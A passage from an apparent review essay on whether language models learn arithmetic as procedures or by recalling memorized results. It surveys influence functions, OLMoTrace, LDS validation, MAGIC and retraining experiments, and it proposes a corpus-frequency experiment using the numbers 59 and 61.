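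Suppose a model always uses the correct formula for a slope, which takes two subtractions and a division. If it gets each step right 99% of the time with common numbers and 90% of the time with rare ones, it will correctly answer 97% of the questions with common numbers and 73% of those with rare numbers. It learned the formula from the same documents in both cases, so those documents could rank high for both kinds of question despite the 24-point gap in accuracy.

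The steps could be less reliable for rare numbers because the model has fewer heuristics for them or represents them less precisely. But the model may also recall the results of some common steps, such as 7 × 8, and use them within a general procedure. Memorization would then explain part of the gap even though the model had not memorized the whole answer.

Ruis and colleagues cite the 2022 study as part of the evidence that reasoning depends on corpus statistics, and they accept that a model can simply retrieve an answer that appeared often enough in training. They conclude only that models can, in principle, produce written steps by combining information from documents about similar procedures.

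This reconciliation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on a single model. GPT-J had to answer without written steps, so it may have computed 23 × 18 quite differently from the way Command R solved its problems. Ruis and colleagues also used only numbers up to 100, all of them common, and didn't compare more frequent numbers with less frequent ones.

One finding that would count against it is that different documents influence the results for common and rare numbers. To test this, researchers could score only the tokens that state a result and compare questions whose numbers are similar in size but differ in frequency. If pages with the exact result ranked highest for common numbers and general worked solutions ranked highest for rare ones, the advantage of common numbers would come largely from recall.

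The type of error can also indicate whether a model uses the same procedure for all numbers. If it does, its mistakes with rare numbers should be miscalculations within the right steps. If it instead chose the wrong formula or skipped steps when the numbers were rare, its procedure would depend on the numbers.

A stronger test would be to remove every statement of certain products from the corpus, keep the operands just as frequent, and train the model again. If the model then did much worse on those products than on others of similar size, it must have relied on having seen the answers. A small drop would be consistent with the model using the same procedure for different products.

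Finally, the accuracy gap might disappear if we compare only numbers of the same size and divisibility. Frequency would then have no effect to reconcile with the influence scores.

Command R's corpus is private, so outsiders can't count how often each number appears in it, but they could measure frequency, accuracy and influence for the same questions with the OLMo models.

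## Checking attribution by retraining

An influence score predicts how a model would change if someone retrained it on slightly different data. It can support a claim about what a model learned from its corpus only if retraining confirms such predictions. Ruis and colleagues relied on these scores as evidence that models learn the slope procedure from code and formulas, but they did not retrain Command R to check them.

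### Matching, estimating and retraining

People also say they have "traced" an answer when they have only found the same words in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in an OLMo model's response that appear word for word in its 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. The tool shows the longest and most unusual matches within about five seconds. In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem and wrote that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things out of 10. The tool found that line, including the formula and result, in the data from the later stages of training.

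The match doesn't establish that OLMo recalled the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading matches as causes. Suppose that an influence function gave its highest score to a different document, a worked solution showing that there are 220 ways to choose 3 things out of 12, and that OLMo still answered 210 after retraining without the matching document. These results would be compatible. The match shows that OLMo could have copied the line. The score would suggest that giving the other solution more weight in training would make the answer more probable. The retraining would show that OLMo can give the answer without the matching document, either because other documents contain the same line or because it can compute 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 / 24. Finding out which would require retraining without any document that states the result.

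Matching can also miss the documents from which a model learned a method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The long matches broke up into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. Changing the numbers in a worked solution would presumably break up matches in the same way.

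### Predicting the effect of removing documents

Researchers usually validate attribution scores as follows:

1. They remove a random set of documents, often 1% of the training data.
2. They add up the scores of those documents to predict how much the loss on a test question will change.
3. They retrain without the documents and measure the actual change.
4. They repeat this with other random sets and calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes.

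The result is called the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. If the predicted increases in loss for four sets are 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and the measured ones are 0.05, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.00, only the middle two sets are in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.8. A score near 0 means the predictions are no better than chance.

Even a high LDS doesn't guarantee a correct answer about recall. A page that states a very common product gets a score near zero, because many other pages state it too. Removing all these pages might still stop the model from giving the answer, but removing random sets would rarely reveal this, because it leaves most of the pages in place.

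Ruis and colleagues used a more targeted test in their appendix. They fine-tuned models on small datasets, removed the documents with the highest influence on 50 test questions, and fine-tuned again five times. For comparison, they removed either random documents or documents chosen by TracIn, a less compute-intensive method that compares gradients without correcting for curvature. The table shows the results for the largest number of documents removed from each dataset.

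| Dataset | Documents removed | Random | TracIn | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, encyclopedia text (perplexity, lower is better) | 300 of 4,656 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| DROP, reading with some arithmetic (accuracy, %) | 2,000 of 8,000 | 57 | 43 | 38 |
| RACE, multiple-choice reading (accuracy, %) | 2,500 of 10,000 | 81 | 79 | 74 |

The influence functions clearly found documents that mattered, since removing them lowered both accuracy and the probability of the right answer. But on DROP, TracIn did nearly as well, and slightly better when 1,000 documents were removed. The test also used fine-tuning on a few thousand documents, whereas the claims about arithmetic concern pretraining on billions of tokens. Ruis and colleagues suggest repeating the test on part of the pretraining data for a 7-billion-parameter model, but describe the cost as enormous.

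### Doubts about influence functions and some replies

Li and colleagues, who found that influence functions mostly fail on large models, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on mixtures of different kinds of examples, then checked whether the top-ranked examples were of the same kind as the test question. With 20 harmful examples among about 230 harmless ones, the influence methods identified the harmful ones at most 7.3% of the time in Llama 2, while comparing the model's internal vectors succeeded 97.7% of the time. But for arithmetic problems of ten types, the influence methods chose the right type 94–99% of the time.

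This is a questionable standard, because the most similar example need not be the one that affected the answer most. Comparing internal vectors will find similar examples whether or not they had any effect. Li and colleagues also tested approximations other than EK-FAC, the one Ruis and colleagues used. But Li and colleagues attribute the failures to causes that apply more widely: errors in estimating the curvature, training that may not have converged, and the fact that a change in a model's weights need not change its behaviour.

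Two papers partly answer the first two points. One of the approximations that Li and colleagues tested was LiSSA, which earlier critics had suspected of not converging in large networks. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) concludes that LiSSA's requirements for convergence are mild for language models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the effect of a long training run even if there is no single best set of weights.

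Mlodozeniec and colleagues also point out that training twice on the same data can produce different models, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. In a small regression example, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. A single retrained model can therefore be misleading. The only way to address the third point is to measure behaviour after retraining, as Ruis and colleagues did with accuracy on DROP.

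### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid approximating the curvature by calculating how every training step contributed to the final result. They give each document i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the document is included and 0 if it isn't. In the simplest form of training, with learning rate η, each step changes the model's weights θ as follows:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · Σ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

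Here ℓᵢ is the loss on document i, and the sum covers the documents used in that step. The final loss on a test question, f, is therefore a function of all the wᵢ, and calculus gives its derivative with respect to each one. The calculation starts at the last step T and works backwards:

Δ_T = ∇f(θ_T)

Δₜ = (I − ηHₜ) · Δₜ₊₁

Score of document i, used at step t = −η · ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)ᵀ · Δₜ₊₁

Δₜ describes how a small change to the weights at step t would affect the final loss through all the later steps. Hₜ is the curvature of the loss at that step. A positive score means that removing the document should lower the loss.

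When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune Google's Gemma 2B, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.97, while EK-FAC and another earlier method did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions got worse as they removed more data, up to 20%, because a derivative describes only small changes. The method also holds the initial weights and the order of the data fixed, so it predicts the effect on this particular model, not the average over many runs. Ilyas and Engstrom consider this the harder problem, because perfect predictions for single models would also give the average, but not the reverse.

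One calculation covers all the training documents, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that it predicts the effect of removing any set of them. But each test question needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The 100 questions that Ruis and colleagues gave each model would therefore take as much compute as 300 to 500 pretraining runs.

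Long training runs also make attribution less accurate. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied related methods that follow the training run. Most of these methods assume a simpler training algorithm than the one developers use. Correcting this raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate they tried. For a Llama model with a billion weights, the corrected method reached 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest. Errors also accumulated over the training steps that followed a document's use.

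### Attribution while a model learns arithmetic

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on models that were learning arithmetic from scratch. The models had 86 or 152 million weights. Half of their training data was web text and half was generated arithmetic, divided equally by tokens into four families:

- worked examples, which start from a number and write out each step, in the same format as the test;
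- primitive facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176, in which no result feeds into another step;
- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in sentences;
- code traces, which show them as lines of a program.

The models were trained on problems with multiplication followed by addition, but never addition followed by multiplication. They were then tested on 200 problems in the missing order, such as (7 + 45) × 3 = 156. The larger model solved all 200 a third of the way through its training on 3 billion tokens. Models trained only on web text solved none, and a search of the web text used for the smaller model found no copies of the test problems.

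Applying MAGIC to the smaller model's entire run failed. The quantity Δ grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even the lower rate multiplies it by more than 10⁵², and 44.7% of the scores became infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of Δ gave finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, not significantly better than chance.

Lee and colleagues then attributed only short stretches of training. They took saved copies of the larger model, trained each for another 100 steps, and compared MAGIC's predictions with the results of 48 retrainings, each leaving out a random 1% of the new data.

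| Stage | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill appears | 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

The method can therefore predict the effect of data while a model is acquiring a skill, but only over short stretches. For the smaller model, with 256 blocks of text per step, the LDS fell from between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps to 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. A simple comparison of gradients scored close to zero even over short stretches, although it sensibly ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful. A plausible ranking therefore doesn't show that a method can predict the results of retraining. This matters for the Command R results, because one argument for those scores is that the top documents were clearly relevant.

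The rankings of individual blocks didn't carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, rankings of the same blocks had correlations of at most 0.09. Ruis and colleagues compared two models of different sizes and also found almost unrelated rankings, but two models of the same size might have differed just as much. Similar families ranked high across runs, which suggests that findings about types of document, such as those containing slope formulas, are more reliable than findings about single pages.

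Primitive facts and worked examples were more than twice as common among both the 5% most helpful and the 5% most harmful blocks as in the data overall. To measure each family's overall benefit, Lee and colleagues removed that family from a longer stretch of training that began as the skill appeared. They removed the same number of blocks, an eighth of the total, from each continuation and averaged the figures over three runs.

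| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 143.7 |

Without the worked examples, the models solved none of the test problems, but they may still have been able to calculate. The examples may have mattered mainly because they showed the models how to write their answers. The models were very sensitive to format, and those trained on arithmetic scored up to 99% on problems written with symbols or in the verbal format but at most 2% on the same problems in ordinary English. The drop from removing primitive facts is more informative, because those facts share neither the test's format nor its chained steps.

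These results don't show whether the models recalled the individual steps. The smaller model's problems involved only about 11,000 products of a starting number and a multiplier, while its corpus contained nearly 2 million different programs. It therefore probably saw most of the products many times. The test problems were new only in the order of their operations. The models mostly failed outside the trained range, with at most 0.5% accuracy on three-digit addition and subtraction.

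Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of code directly by pretraining one small model on code and another on web text, then giving both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 problems, and the other solved 26. Pretraining on code seemed to prepare the model to learn arithmetic faster, but removing code traces during the arithmetic phase did no more harm than removing random blocks.

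### Tracing a component or choosing better data

Researchers can also ask which documents helped form a particular part of a model. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" has appeared earlier in a text, the head makes B more probable after the next A. Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the test loss in the influence formula with a measure of the head's behaviour and applied it to Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights.

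The highest-ranked texts, such as XML files, tables and even meaningless strings, were full of repetition. Chen and colleagues then retrained the models over the period when the heads form. Removing the most influential samples, up to 10% of the total, delayed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. This is good evidence that the influential texts affected the mechanism, but the heads eventually became about equally strong with or without these changes. A document can therefore speed up learning without being necessary for what the model finally learns. Chen and colleagues didn't study arithmetic, but the same approach could show which texts help to form the neurons that GPT-J or Llama use for addition.

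Two studies from 2025 used influence scores to choose training data for mathematics. In one, *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on worked solutions after removing the 10% that, according to their influence scores, did little for correct answers and pushed the model towards wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K was 81.1%, compared with 77.2% with all the data and 78.4% after removing a random 10%. They trained only once per setting, and data chosen with Llama did not consistently help a Qwen model.

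*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones, and hard programming tasks with easy ones, after influence scores favoured that mixture. Accuracy on a 30-problem competition from 2024 rose from 10% to 20%, a difference of only three problems. Both studies suggest that influence scores can help improve a dataset, but neither tests whether the models learned a procedure or memorized answers.

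### An experiment to test the effect of frequency

To find out whether frequency itself makes arithmetic easier, researchers would have to change how often matched numbers, such as the neighbouring primes 59 and 61, occur in the training data and then retrain the model. Doubling such primes gives more matched pairs, such as 118 and 122.

The experiment could start from an open corpus and use five versions of it:

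- an unaltered version;
- two versions with extra mentions in ordinary sentences, one making 59 ten times as common as 61 and the other doing the reverse;
- two versions with the extra mentions in written-out sums, again one for each direction.

Reversing the frequencies lets researchers compare 59 with itself, so that other differences between the two numbers don't affect the comparison. The added sentences, such as "Turn to page 59", should make sense with either number so that the topics stay the same. Replacing numbers in existing text would be riskier, because Fu and colleagues found that models learn much less about numbers that no longer fit their context. The extra sums should use only half of the possible second operands, so that the other half can be used to test whether practice with 59 helps with sums the model hasn't practised.

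The training data would need sums both with and without written steps. The models in *MathaMAGICal* scored zero when they had to give only the answer, because they had learned to write out their work. It would also be important to test copies of each model saved at the point in training when it gets about half of the problems right, since no gap can appear when accuracy is near 0% or 100%.

The accounts of how models do arithmetic predict different gains for the number that becomes more common:

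| Account | Extra ordinary mentions | Extra sums, tested on the same sums | Extra sums, tested on other sums | Effect of written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | No gain | Large gain | No gain | Gain only if the extra text states results used in the steps |
| Heuristics | Little or no gain | Gain | Smaller gain, partly shared with nearby numbers | Smaller gain, since the steps use smaller numbers |
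| General procedure, but rare numbers are represented less precisely | Gain | Gain | Similar gain | Remaining errors occur mainly in reading or splitting the number |
| General procedure, with all numbers represented equally well | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |

If 59 and 61 did equally well in every version, the correlation with frequency would probably come from size and divisibility, at least for models like these. The unaltered version is necessary because heuristics learned from sums with 59 might also help with 61, in which case comparing only the two numbers would underestimate the benefit. Repeating the experiment with a different tokenizer would also be useful, because if each digit is a separate token, practice with 5 and 9 in other numbers may make the frequency of 59 less important.

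A small version, with five corpora and three random seeds each, would be practical, taking about 350 hours on the hardware used for the larger *MathaMAGICal* model. The last 2,765 of that model's 91,553 training steps took 0.7 hours, so a full run takes about 23 hours. In the removal experiment, the three runs with random blocks removed solved 143, 146 and 155 of 200 problems, a spread of 6 percentage points, so three seeds could reveal a difference of 10 or 20 points but not one of 2 points.

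At this size, the experiment should use addition. Multiplication without written steps needs a larger model, such as the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training it once takes roughly 1,800 times as much computation as training the small model. Researchers could save nearly half of that computation by starting from the copy saved after 65,000 steps and changing the remaining data. The performance gap was 34.4 points at that step and grew to 66.0 points by the end of the original run, so a change in frequency would still have time to affect it. However, a null result would be less convincing than one from a complete run, because the early training would have used the original frequencies.

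Outsiders can't do any of this for leading commercial models, because they have neither the corpus nor the means to repeat the training run. Fine-tuning a finished model wouldn't undo what it learned from the original data. The developers could run the experiment by training a smaller model on a sample of their corpus, and they could publish the counts and accuracies without releasing the text.
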